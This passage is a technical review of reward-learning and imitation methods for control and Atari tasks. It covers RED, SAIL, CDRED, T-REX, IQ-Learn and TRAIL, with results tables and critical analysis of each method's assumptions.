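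Other researchers had mixed results with RED. Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared seven imitation methods with the same tuning budget on a different physics simulator, again with thinned data. RED scored higher than behavioural cloning on Walker2d (548 against 220) but lower on Ant (403 against 629), Hopper (641 against 1,006) and HalfCheetah (−1,374 against 509). GMMIL did best overall, and no clear ranking emerged among the other newer methods. RED did train faster than GAIL on Hopper, taking about 34 minutes rather than 44. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), an agent trained with RED's reward soon reached a level at which all its rewards were almost identical. The paper attributes this to RED settling the reward before the policy starts to learn.

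### Driving past obstacles

In the RED paper's driving simulator experiment, a person drove once, at about 100 km/h, along a straight three-lane track with randomly placed obstacles. The learner controlled the steering and accelerator. It received 24 numbers as input, 20 of which were distance readings from a simulated laser scanner. It had no direct information about the width of the track or the existence of obstacles.

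Every method started from a behavioural clone and then trained in the simulator. The score is the distance driven without a collision, over five runs on the same track.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 395 | 1,576 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,033 | 474 | 1,956 |
| GMMIL | 2,024 | 981 | 3,624 |
| Autoencoder | 4,378 | 1,726 | 7,485 |
| RED | 4,825 | 1,552 | 7,485 |
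| Human expert | 7,485 | 0 | 7,485 |

On average, RED covered 64% of the track and GAIL 11%. GAIL's average was below that of the clone it started from, but five runs are too few to be sure that training made it worse. During training, Wang and colleagues saw GAIL lose its ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed the reward. RED's reward function was fixed, and it gave a reward close to zero whenever the car was about to hit something, because the human driver had never been in that position.

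However, Wang and colleagues helped RED by adding a penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state. If the reward on the last step is below a set fraction of the expert's average reward, the learner loses a multiple of that average. The researchers choose both the fraction and the multiple. In this simulator a collision ends the run, so the rule effectively penalizes crashing. The results table lists the penalty only for RED and the autoencoder, the two methods that did best.

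The paper gives no driving scores for RED without the crash penalty, so it is hard to know how much the penalty contributed. RED's ordinary reward is never negative, so without the penalty a crash would only deprive the learner of the rewards it could have earned later. Researchers could also add a crash penalty to GAIL. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can learn a lot from one drive using a support-based reward with a crash penalty, but it doesn't show that the support-based reward alone beats an adversarial one.

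### Resemblance without purpose

RED's reward measures how closely an action resembles the demonstrations, not whether it serves the expert's goal. This hardly mattered in the driving test, because the human driver avoided danger and RED therefore gave dangerous positions a low reward. But the driver also never entered many safe positions, and RED gives these a low reward too. If the driver had an odd habit, such as swerving slightly before every obstacle, the reward would favour the swerve as much as avoiding the obstacle.

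This rules out one of the main attractions of IRL, the hope of doing better than the expert. A policy that found a faster or safer line would lose reward for it. Unlike GAIL's reward, RED's doesn't become flat once the policy matches the expert, so it could train a new policy in the same environment. It is much less likely to help in a changed environment. If someone moves the wall in Fu and colleagues' maze, the only open route to the goal runs through states that the expert never visited, where the reward would be close to zero.

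A more basic problem is that a stochastic expert may take any action. A Boltzmann-rational expert gives even very bad actions some probability, so the support of its policy contains every action, and with unlimited data RED's reward would be 1 everywhere. The corridor expert, for example, wants to press right and does so 73% of the time. After enough demonstrations, the predictor has been trained on both buttons many times in every cell and matches the target closely for each, so both buttons earn nearly the same reward. A behavioural clone would still press right 73% of the time.

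Wang and colleagues recognise this limit, but reply that with unlimited data RED would be unnecessary because behavioural cloning would succeed by itself. That is reasonable for the extreme case, and with limited data the error does remain somewhat higher for rare actions. But the limit still means that more demonstrations can make the reward less informative, which is odd for a method that learns from demonstrations.

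### Weighting a discriminator by familiarity

The follow-up in 2020 combined RED with GAIL. Each seemed to offer what the other lacked: GAIL's reward adapts to the current policy, but its discriminator is unreliable where there is little expert data, and RED indicates where that is. Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) multiplies the two:

r(s,a) = exp(−σL(s,a)) × D(s,a).

Suppose the discriminator mistakenly gives an unfamiliar action a D of 0.9, while RED gives it a reward of 0.05. Multiplying the two gives 0.045. A familiar expert action with a D of 0.5 and a RED reward of 0.95 earns 0.475, more than ten times as much. Adding them instead would give 0.95 and 1.45, a much weaker correction, and the team's early experiments with addition performed noticeably worse.

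Wang and colleagues also proved that, as demonstrations accumulate, SAIL's reward for actions outside the support shrinks at least as fast as the faster-shrinking of its two components, RED and GAIL. The proof assumes a rate for each component. RED's rate comes from its kernel version, but no one had established a rate for GAIL.

The table compares the methods on thinned demonstrations, four per task except for Humanoid, which had 80. Like SAIL here, "Bounded GAIL" uses D itself as the reward instead of −ln(1 − D). For each method, the team trained five policies and reported the best one.

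| Task | Expert | RED | GAIL | Bounded GAIL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,778 | 1,056 | 3,826 | 3,810 | 3,812 |
| Reacher | −3.7 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,160 | −0.2 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 |
| Walker2d | 5,506 | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 |
| Ant | 4,821 | 1,005 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 |
| Humanoid | 10,413 | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,132 | 10,590 |

SAIL clearly improved on GAIL for Ant and Humanoid, but most of each gain came from bounding the reward, which is unrelated to RED. The familiarity weighting mainly made the policies more consistent. On Humanoid, bounded GAIL's policy occasionally crashed, which raised its standard deviation across episodes to 1,859, compared with 52 for SAIL. Neither SAIL's policy nor RED's crashed, but RED's had a poor gait.

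Another experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, with ten demonstrations by a person. Under the game's normal rules, GAIL and SAIL both matched the human's score of about 254. When all early endings were removed, so that episodes continued after a crash or landing, the two versions of GAIL scored 170 and −69 (the paper is inconsistent about which is which), partly because the spacecraft sometimes hovered over the landing site to collect more reward. SAIL still scored 257. The human switched the engines off after landing in the demonstrations, so SAIL's RED component strongly favours doing nothing on the ground.

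This doesn't fully remove the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in positive rewards. SAIL's reward is never negative either, and during training its policies still alternated between landing and partly hovering. In a third version of the game, where only a successful landing ended the episode, the two forms of GAIL scored −7 and 4. Adding absorbing states, which were designed to correct this bias, raised the scores to 110 and 186. SAIL scored above 250 with or without them, so RED's component helped more than absorbing states on this task.

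### Labelling data that already exists

The lack of guidance far from the expert matters less when the learner doesn't need to explore. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, some good and some bad, without acting in the environment. *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) uses reward distillation to label such data. Its method, ReLOAD, trains a predictor on a single expert trajectory, then gives each recorded step a reward of −L. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the labelled data. The predictor's input is pairs of successive states, without actions, so the method could also use demonstrations without recorded actions.

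Using −L instead of exp(−σL) keeps the difference between an error of 1 and an error of 1.5. The exponential is optional and is meant to stop extreme values from destabilising training.

Across nine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, ReLOAD's normalised scores added up to 733, compared with 692 for the same offline algorithm trained on the true rewards. An earlier method that aligns whole trajectories with the expert's reached 732.8. All scores are averages over ten training runs. The earlier method took about ten minutes to produce its labels, while ReLOAD took less than one. Chaudhary and Behera used the trajectory with the highest true reward in each dataset as the expert demonstration, so although ReLOAD needs no other reward labels, someone still has to identify a good demonstration.

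They also offer a theorem that the average error is larger on the mixed data than on the expert's, but it is weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are. The theorem assumes that the error is high on some of the unfamiliar data, which is most of what it is meant to prove, and the proof then wrongly treats the error as high on all of it. If the expert's average error is 1, and half of the unfamiliar steps have an error of 1.5 while the other half have none, the average on the unfamiliar steps is only 0.75.

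A reward that ranks actions correctly may also be difficult to learn from. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) uses the error as a penalty to keep an offline policy close to the recorded actions. The policy adjusts its actions by following the slope of the error downwards. It learned to clone the recorded behaviour with only one of the network designs compared. With the others, the policy got stuck at errors far above those of the recorded actions.

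### Two predictors and a visit count

*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) returns to learning by practice and changes RED in several ways. Its method, CDRED, is part of an agent that plans with a world model, which is a learned simulator. One network compresses each observation into a latent state of 512 numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that state. Before each move, the agent simulates many short sequences of actions, adds each sequence's predicted rewards to the estimated value of its final state, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

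CDRED computes its reward from latent states instead of raw observations. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a reward built on raw observations performed slightly worse on a simple task and failed completely on a high-dimensional one. Compressing observations probably helps because raw ones can be unfamiliar in many ways that are irrelevant to the task.

The reward also uses two predictors, one trained on the expert's data, as in RED, and the other on the agent's own. The reward is higher where the expert's predictor is accurate, and slightly higher where the agent's predictor is inaccurate because the agent has seldom been there. This second bonus encourages a policy that starts far from the expert to leave the states where it starts.

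The agent's predictor keeps training, so its error must remain meaningful for a long time. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two weaknesses of the original technique: it depends on how the random network is initialized, and its signal fades as the predictor improves. CDRED's solution comes from *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which uses several random targets and one predictor. Each time an input comes up in training, the predictor receives the output of one target, chosen at random. It can't match all the targets, so its best prediction after n draws is the average of the n outputs it has received.

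That average reveals how large n is. For a given input, let μ be the mean of the targets' outputs and B the mean of their squares, so that their variance is B − μ². The average of n random draws, f, has a variance of (B − μ²)/n. It follows that

(f² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

is equal, on average, to 1/n. For example, if there are two targets and their outputs are +1 and −1, then μ = 0 and B = 1. After one draw, f² is always 1. After four draws, it averages a quarter.

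A single estimate can be far off. If the outputs are 0 and 2, the formula gives −1, 0 or 3 after two draws, though its expected value is ½. A negative value is awkward because the method then takes the square root to estimate 1/√n, the traditional exploration bonus for a state that an agent has visited n times. In CDRED, n isn't quite a count of visits, because the program draws a new target at every training update, and a stored pair's n grows each time the program reuses it. Latent states are also continuous and rarely repeat exactly. The estimate is best understood as a rough measure of how much similar data the predictor has trained on.

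For each predictor f, CDRED combines this estimate with the ordinary error:

b(f) = α‖f − μ‖² + (1 − α) × (estimate of 1/√n).

The reward is then

R = ζ g(−σ b(expert's predictor)) − (1 − ζ) g(−σ b(agent's predictor)).

The function g can be the exponential, as in RED, or can leave its input unchanged. Li and colleagues used the unchanged version in all their main experiments, with α = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8, so the reward they tested simplifies to

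R = σ × [0.2 b(agent's predictor) − 0.8 b(expert's predictor)].

With σ = 1, the reward is −0.78 in a state that is familiar to the agent (b = 0.1) but not to the expert (b = 1). It is −0.60 in a state that is new to both, so the agent gets slightly more reward for exploring than for staying in states that only it knows. In a state that the expert often visited (b = 0.1) and the agent has just found (b = 1), the reward is 0.12. As the agent spends time there, its own b falls to 0.1 and the reward drops to −0.06, which is still well above the reward in states unfamiliar to the expert. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one therefore remains higher in the expert's states after the agent has learned to imitate the expert.

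CDRED gives up RED's main appeal, a fixed reward, because its reward depends on the agent's behaviour, as a discriminator's does. But each predictor is trained only to match the random targets on its own data, not to separate the agent from the expert, so neither can become too good at telling them apart.

It isn't obvious which change helps more. Li and colleagues motivate the second predictor by noting that RED's rewards are close to zero far from the expert, but dropping the exponential largely solves that problem by itself. With the unchanged g, reducing the error from 1.5 to 1 raises the reward noticeably even without the agent's predictor. Their comparisons suggest that both changes matter. Adding the second predictor sped up learning on simple tasks and improved the final result on complex ones. Keeping the exponential made no difference on a simple task, but training with it was unstable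 on a simulated dog with 38 controls. If ζ is so small that exploration dominates, the agent fails to learn.

### Robot arms, simulated bodies and camera images

The main comparison is with IQ-MPC, which the same three researchers described a year earlier in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024). IQ-MPC also plans with a world model, but it has no separate reward model and instead derives rewards from a value function learned through an adversarial objective. The other methods in the table are behavioural cloning; IQ-Learn, an adversarial method without a world model; and CFIL, which estimates how likely each state-action pair is under the expert and under the agent.

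The table shows success rates for six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each method had 100 demonstrations per task, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | CFIL | IQ-MPC | CDRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 58% | 61% | 0% | 53% | 96% |
| Bin Picking | 43% | 75% | 1% | 79% | 99% |
| Reach Wall | 10% | 90% | 1% | 31% | 98% |
| Stick Pull | 2% | 34% | 0% | 13% | 92% |
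| Stick Push | 42% | 76% | 0% | 23% | 94% |
| Soccer | 4% | 73% | 1% | 12% | 81% |

CDRED did best on every task, often by a margin too large to be explained by the small number of runs (three). Its lead over IQ-MPC is partly due to IQ-MPC's poor performance here, as even IQ-Learn, which has no world model, beat IQ-MPC on five of the six tasks. Li and colleagues attribute IQ-MPC's poor results to an over-accurate discriminator, which remained a problem even with a gradient penalty. CFIL failed almost completely, which suggests that its settings didn't suit these tasks. The gaps were much smaller on three tasks from ManiSkill2, another robot-arm benchmark, where CDRED succeeded 87%, 93% and 84% of the time, compared with 79%, 89% and 82% for the best alternative.

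CDRED and IQ-MPC performed about equally well on three of six simulated tasks. On two others, running as a cheetah and standing as a dog, IQ-MPC's performance collapsed after long training while CDRED's held steady. On the sixth, a reaching task, IQ-MPC never matched the expert. Li and colleagues also measured the size of the training gradients as a sign of stability. On the cheetah task, it averaged 132 for IQ-MPC and 0.34 for CDRED. These figures are weaker evidence than the learning curves, because the two methods minimise different losses and gradient size depends on the scale of the loss.

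CDRED had far more expert data than RED had in its driving test. Li and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for most tasks and 500 for the high-dimensional bodies. They report that five were enough to reach the expert's level on the cheetah and Bin Picking tasks, the only two they checked. All the demonstrations came from trained copies of TD-MPC2, the reinforcement learning agent on which CDRED's world model is based. These experts are skilled and consistent, and their behaviour may be unusually easy for a similar agent to reproduce. The experiments don't show how well CDRED would learn from people, whose behaviour varies more.

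In the last set of experiments, the agent received camera images instead of exact positions and speeds. With 100 demonstrations per task, CDRED did better than IQ-MPC on the cheetah and the reaching task and about as well on a walking robot. Li and colleagues made these demonstrations by taking trajectories from an expert that used exact positions and rendering each state as an image. When they instead used an expert that had learned from images, IQ-MPC also did well on the cheetah.

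## Atari games: reward learning from screen images

CDRED learned from camera images in 2025, but a few years earlier reward learning had failed on images. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, noted that no IRL algorithm had reached human level on any Atari game. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward, already beat people on 70% of the games.

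An Atari agent usually sees the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated Humanoid. Rewards in games also change abruptly. A shot that misses its target by one pixel scores nothing, whereas a walking robot's reward rises smoothly with its speed. An expert may also do opposite things in nearly identical situations, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. A reward network that can't distinguish the two situations rates both directions about equally, so the policy may move a little in each direction and hit the obstacle.

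Tucker and colleagues started from AIRL, whose discriminator contains a learned score for each state and action. They gave it convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and otherwise changed as little as possible. This version earned some points in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, but it never did better than random play on Atari games.

### Three repairs

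One problem was overfitting. At each update, the discriminator compared the demonstrations with the policy's latest 1,024 steps of play. With so little data and such large inputs, it could memorise the expert's recordings instead of learning how the expert plays, and its output then gave the policy little to learn from. Tucker and colleagues therefore also trained it on several earlier batches of play, much as Fu and colleagues had done in their transfer tests.

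To measure the overfitting, they showed the discriminator new games played by the same expert. If it rejects more than half of these frames, it must have memorized the training recordings. The larger dataset cut the rejection rate drastically, though some overfitting remained.

The reward also changes while the policy is learning from it (a non-stationary reward). PPO, the algorithm that trained the policy, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and the expectation is based on rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator. Suppose a good action earns 2 and a bad one earns 1, and the next update raises these to 6 and 5. The good action is still better by 1, but both now look much better than expected, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever one it tries. Tucker and colleagues rescaled the rewards after each update to keep their mean and spread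 fixed. In the example, if both actions are equally common, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1 both before and after the update.

Rescaling the rewards can't help if the update changes which action earns more. Tucker and colleagues justify rescaling by saying that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this justification is incomplete. The claim doesn't hold when a player can end the game early, as GAIL's bias towards long episodes shows.

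The remaining fix addressed a shortage of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs millions of frames to learn from an Atari screen, and recording that much expert play would be slow and expensive. But the underlying game is often simple. Pong can be described by the score and the positions and speeds of a ball and two paddles. Tucker and colleagues trained an autoencoder on frames from random play, which required no expert, and gave the reward network the autoencoder's short code for each image instead of the image itself. The policy still received the full image, because it can train on as many frames as it needs.

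Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose the ball, because a four-pixel ball covers less than a thousandth of the frame and leaving it out hardly affects the average error. The new design sorted each pixel into one of a few learned classes, each with its own typical shade of grey. This suits games drawn in a few colours, and it kept the ball in Pong much sharper.

### Catcher and Enduro

For each test, Tucker and colleagues used eight demonstrations from an expert policy trained on the game's real score. On Catcher, the best versions did about as well as the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, the unrepaired version scored zero, the same as random play. The repaired versions scored some points, compared with over 400 for the expert. They accelerated and stayed on the road but had not learned to avoid other cars.

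Most of the improvement apparently came from the larger dataset. The compressed code made no difference on Catcher, and on Enduro the version with raw images and more data also scored points. Training on 1,024 encoded Enduro frames led to less overfitting than training on over 16,000 raw ones, but the driving did not improve to match, so overfitting was probably not the only obstacle. The experiments did not test rescaling by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

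### Learning from ranked games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which takes recorded games ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives the better games more reward. It needs the screen images but not the player's actions. Unlike adversarial methods, it does not train a policy against a discriminator.

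For two recordings i and j, T-REX adds up the predicted rewards of the states in each to get totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, and estimates

probability that j is better = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

The loss is −ln of this probability, summed over pairs in which j has the higher rank. If the totals for i and j are 2 and 3, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. The probability again follows the Boltzmann formula, applied here to a judge who compares two recordings. T-REX finishes learning the reward before policy training starts, so the reward stays fixed while the policy trains.

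A learner given unranked demonstrations has to assume that what the player did was close to what the player wanted. Suppose a beginner plays Breakout three times and breaks 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A method that matches the average will aim for about 12. If someone ranks the three games in that order, the learner can infer that more bricks are better and aim for 100. A ranking also rules out the reward of zero everywhere that troubled Ng and Russell. That reward gives every pair a probability of ½ and a loss of 0.69, so any reward that orders the pairs correctly fits better.

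However, a ranking doesn't show why one game is better than another. The beginner's better games probably also lasted longer, so a reward for staying alive would fit the ranking just as well.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 attempts by a reinforcement learning agent at different points in its training, when it was still playing badly. They ranked the attempts by real score, which gave 66 pairs. For most of the games, they cut the recordings into short snippets to make 6,000 training pairs. They hid the score and the number of lives so the network could not use them to work out the ranking.

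T-REX was compared with two imitation methods. Cloning from observation infers the player's actions from successive frames and copies them. GAIL received ten demonstrations from the best of the recorded agents, including the true actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
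| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games and more than doubled the best demonstration's score on four of them. A method that imitates poor play can't be expected to beat the best demonstration, but behavioral cloning scored below even the average demonstration on every game, and GAIL did so on every game except Space Invaders. The scores come from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat higher than a typical run's, but most of the gaps are far too large for this to matter.

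An agent can score highly even when its learned reward is wrong. On Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the real score poorly, but the agent still scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration had shown.

The rankings also came from the real score, which reward learning is supposed to do without. Brown and colleagues therefore asked paid workers to compare videos of the same games. The workers' majority choices agreed with the real score on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these comparisons, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five games, but its Enduro score fell from 587 to 0.03. In another test, T-REX learned from games played by human novices and ranked by score. It beat the best human game on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse on Ms Pacman and scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge.

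### Why T-REX did not learn to win at Pong

T-REX scored −2 on Pong, better than any demonstration, but the agent had not learned to win. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward had overfitted to the poor demonstrations and favoured long games without a decisive win or loss.

A likely reason is that a game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and even the best demonstration was a defeat by six points. A 21–0 defeat lasts for 21 points and a 21–15 defeat for 36, so among lost games, longer ones are better. The relationship reverses among games the player wins, but the demonstrations included none.

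The way T-REX chooses snippets may have made this worse. It usually takes the snippet from the better game at the same point as the snippet from the worse game, or later. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule, which a successor to T-REX also uses, stops the reward from falling below its starting level. In a contest, the reward ought to fall when the player is losing.

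The other detail is where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding a constant to every reward changes the totals of two equally long snippets by the same amount, so the ranking loss can't determine the constant. Brown and colleagues converted the learned reward to a number between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so every extra step earned a positive reward, as it does under GAIL's always-positive formula. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Pong.

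SPLASH, proposed by Crowley and colleagues, adds a rule for contests. The final state of a won game must earn more reward than any starting state, and the final state of a lost game must earn less. SPLASH also compares whole games, because snippets from different stages of a long task may not be comparable. That problem may be why T-REX scored zero on Hero, in which the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. SPLASH clearly outperformed T-REX's successor on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between boats.

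### Near-expert play from twenty games

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest without using rankings. To find the highest value plus entropy in Ho and Ermon's objective, a learner would normally have to run reinforcement learning for each candidate reward. IQ-Learn instead trains one network to output soft values Q, and calculates the reward from them:

r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s) is again the soft value, ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

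The network's outputs are always the correct soft values for the reward calculated this way, so the highest value plus entropy is V at the start of the game. Training adjusts Q to widen the expert's lead, with a penalty on large rewards, and the Boltzmann formula turns Q directly into a policy. The reward and the policy always match because both come from the same network. The formula works for a game with a few buttons, but for continuous actions, as in the robot-arm tests of CDRED, IQ-Learn also needs a separate policy network.

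With 20 expert demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. It needed about 300,000 steps of practice, while GAIL still played almost randomly after a million. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on the game's dynamics, so it can't simply be reused in a changed environment.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol on two games. Their method, QVIRL, estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. AVRIL is an earlier method with the same aim. The table gives average scores and standard errors.

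| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |

With 20 good demonstrations, plain cloning nearly reaches Pong's maximum score of 21, so Pong is a poor test of reward learning. The result also suggests that images were only part of the difficulty in 2018, and that unstable adversarial training accounted for much of the rest.

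QVIRL's advantage is that it indicates how uncertain its reward is. For each action, it learns an average value, the uncertainty in that value, and how that uncertainty correlates with those of other actions. It converts these into a distribution over rewards with a formula much like IQ-Learn's. In small grid worlds, its 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL's. Bajgar and colleagues report no such check for Atari, but QVIRL predicted the expert's actions in unseen games better than the other methods. The test somewhat favored QVIRL, because the expert was a program that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, as QVIRL assumes, and the researchers set by hand, for each game, how to judge whether two screens are similar.

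### Beating the expert after a few seconds of play

Zhao, Yu and colleagues used far less expert data in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Their agent saw only about the first tenth of what an expert did before losing a life, which was about 70 steps in Beam Rider and 12 in Star Gunner.

Imitation Learning with Double Exploration adds two bonuses to the reward from a discriminator that uses Peng and colleagues' information bottleneck. One bonus rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has recently visited. The other grows with the error of a model trained on the demonstration to predict the next state, whereas RED's reward shrinks as prediction error grows.

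The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Game | Expert | Discriminator only | Both bonuses, no discriminator | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 16,526 | 25,361 |

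The full method beat the expert on all six games, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score. IQ-Learn, given the same fragments, scored below the expert on every game. On Star Gunner, the full method's lead is small and very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 38,557 across runs.

These high scores are weak evidence that the agent inferred what the expert wanted, because it still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score without the discriminator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on tasks that reward seeking novelty, as Atari games often do. When they replaced half the expert's actions in the Beam Rider demonstrations with random ones, the method scored 10,735, almost as much as before. They present this as robustness to noise, but the score would also barely change if the demonstrations hardly mattered. On the simulated Walker2d body, where exploring is less likely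 to produce a good gait, the full method scored 998 and an earlier method based on the prediction-error bonus alone scored 997.

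## Robot arms with distracting objects: rewards built on irrelevant features

A camera image of a robot at work shows many details irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the gripper, the lighting and other objects on the table. A discriminator is trained only to tell the expert from the agent, so it can use any of these details that differ between the two. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that GAIL's discriminator does use such spurious features on simulated robot arms, and that this can make its reward useless.

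At the start of training, the agent can't pick up the block, so a lifted block is good evidence that a frame came from the expert. Once the agent lifts the block as often as the expert does, only irrelevant differences remain between their frames. The discriminator then relies on those differences, so the reward stops reflecting the task and the agent gets worse. An image-generating network could remove the differences by changing the pixels, but a robot arm can't change how its gripper looks.

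### An example with two features

Suppose each frame has two independent features: whether the block is lifted, and whether the gripper looks dark or light. The block is lifted in 80% of the expert's frames. For each feature in a frame, the best discriminator divides the frequency of its value in the expert's frames by the frequency in the agent's. Multiplying the two ratios gives the odds, D/(1 − D), and GAIL's reward of −ln(1 − D) equals ln(1 + odds).

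If the agent lifts the block in 10% of frames, the ratio is 8 for a lifted block and 2/9 for one on the table. If the gripper looks dark in 75% of the expert's frames and 25% of the agent's, the ratio for a light gripper is 1/3. A frame with a light gripper then earns ln(1 + 8/3) = 1.30 if the block is lifted and ln(1 + 2/27) = 0.07 if it isn't, so lifting adds 1.23. The table gives this bonus for other cases with a light gripper.

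| Gripper looks dark (expert / agent) | Agent lifts in 10% of frames | In 60% | In 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0 |

The bonus disappears at 80% even when colour is uninformative. This is the usual flat reward after perfect imitation, and it does little harm in the top row, because an agent that slips back to 60% gets a bonus of 0.44 for lifting again. In the bottom row, that bonus is only 0.008, while the occasional frame in which the gripper looks dark earns about 4 or 5. The useful signal is therefore much smaller than the noise, which the agent can't control.

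A real network may do worse than this ideal discriminator. Once colour separates nearly all the training frames, the network's few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning about the block.

### Frames that should look the same

TRAIL, the method in the 2019 paper, uses two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, that contain no information about the task. Only spurious features distinguish the two sets, so the discriminator should not be able to tell them apart. By default, Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 frames of each episode, before the expert or the agent has done anything.

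Let G be GAIL's training score for the discriminator, which is the sum of ln D over expert frames and ln(1 − D) over agent frames. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(ordinary frames) − G(constraining frames),

but the second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining frames correctly. Suppose it gives an early expert frame a D of 0.9 and an early agent frame a D of 0.1. The second term then contributes 0.21, and it would contribute 1.39 if both values were 0.5, so the discriminator gains by forgetting whatever separates the two frames. Without the cut-off at one half, it could gain even more by learning to label the frames the wrong way round.

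TRAIL also restarts the agent's episode early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's running median for 10 steps in a row. Successful frames therefore remain rare in the agent's data, and the discriminator continues to associate success with the expert. In the example, this keeps the agent in the left-hand column of the table even after it has learned to lift the block. The discriminator then no longer compares the two full occupancy measures, so Ho and Ermon's argument that the best policy matches the expert doesn't apply.

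### Lifting, stacking and inserting

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on two simulated arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer. For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations by controlling the arm remotely. The agent received 64-by-64-pixel camera images and readings from the arm's sensors. It scored one point for each step on which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode. Only a comparison agent learned from this true reward.

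The four main tasks were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking with a toy banana and inserting one object into another. TRAIL reached the human demonstrators' level on all four. Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting but did not solve the others, and plain GAIL solved lifting at best. GAIL with early stopping matched TRAIL on lifting but failed completely on insertion. The agent trained on the true reward also solved only lifting, probably because it received no reward until it had completed a task.

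Żołna and colleagues then made lifting harder in two ways. When they changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations, GAIL with early stopping got worse, while TRAIL still outperformed the human demonstrators. When they put two extra blocks on the table, every version of GAIL did worse. Neither change affected cloning, which doesn't involve distinguishing the expert from the agent.

The table gives approximate scores at the best point in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation means randomly changing the brightness, colours, cropping and rotation of the discriminator's images.

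| Method | Lifting | Lifting with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 30 |
| The same, no augmentation | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| TRAIL, no augmentation | 165 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The discriminator's output, D, was close to 1 for expert frames from the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for those from 25 new demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping also scored much higher when the agent's episodes started from the same layouts as the demonstrations.

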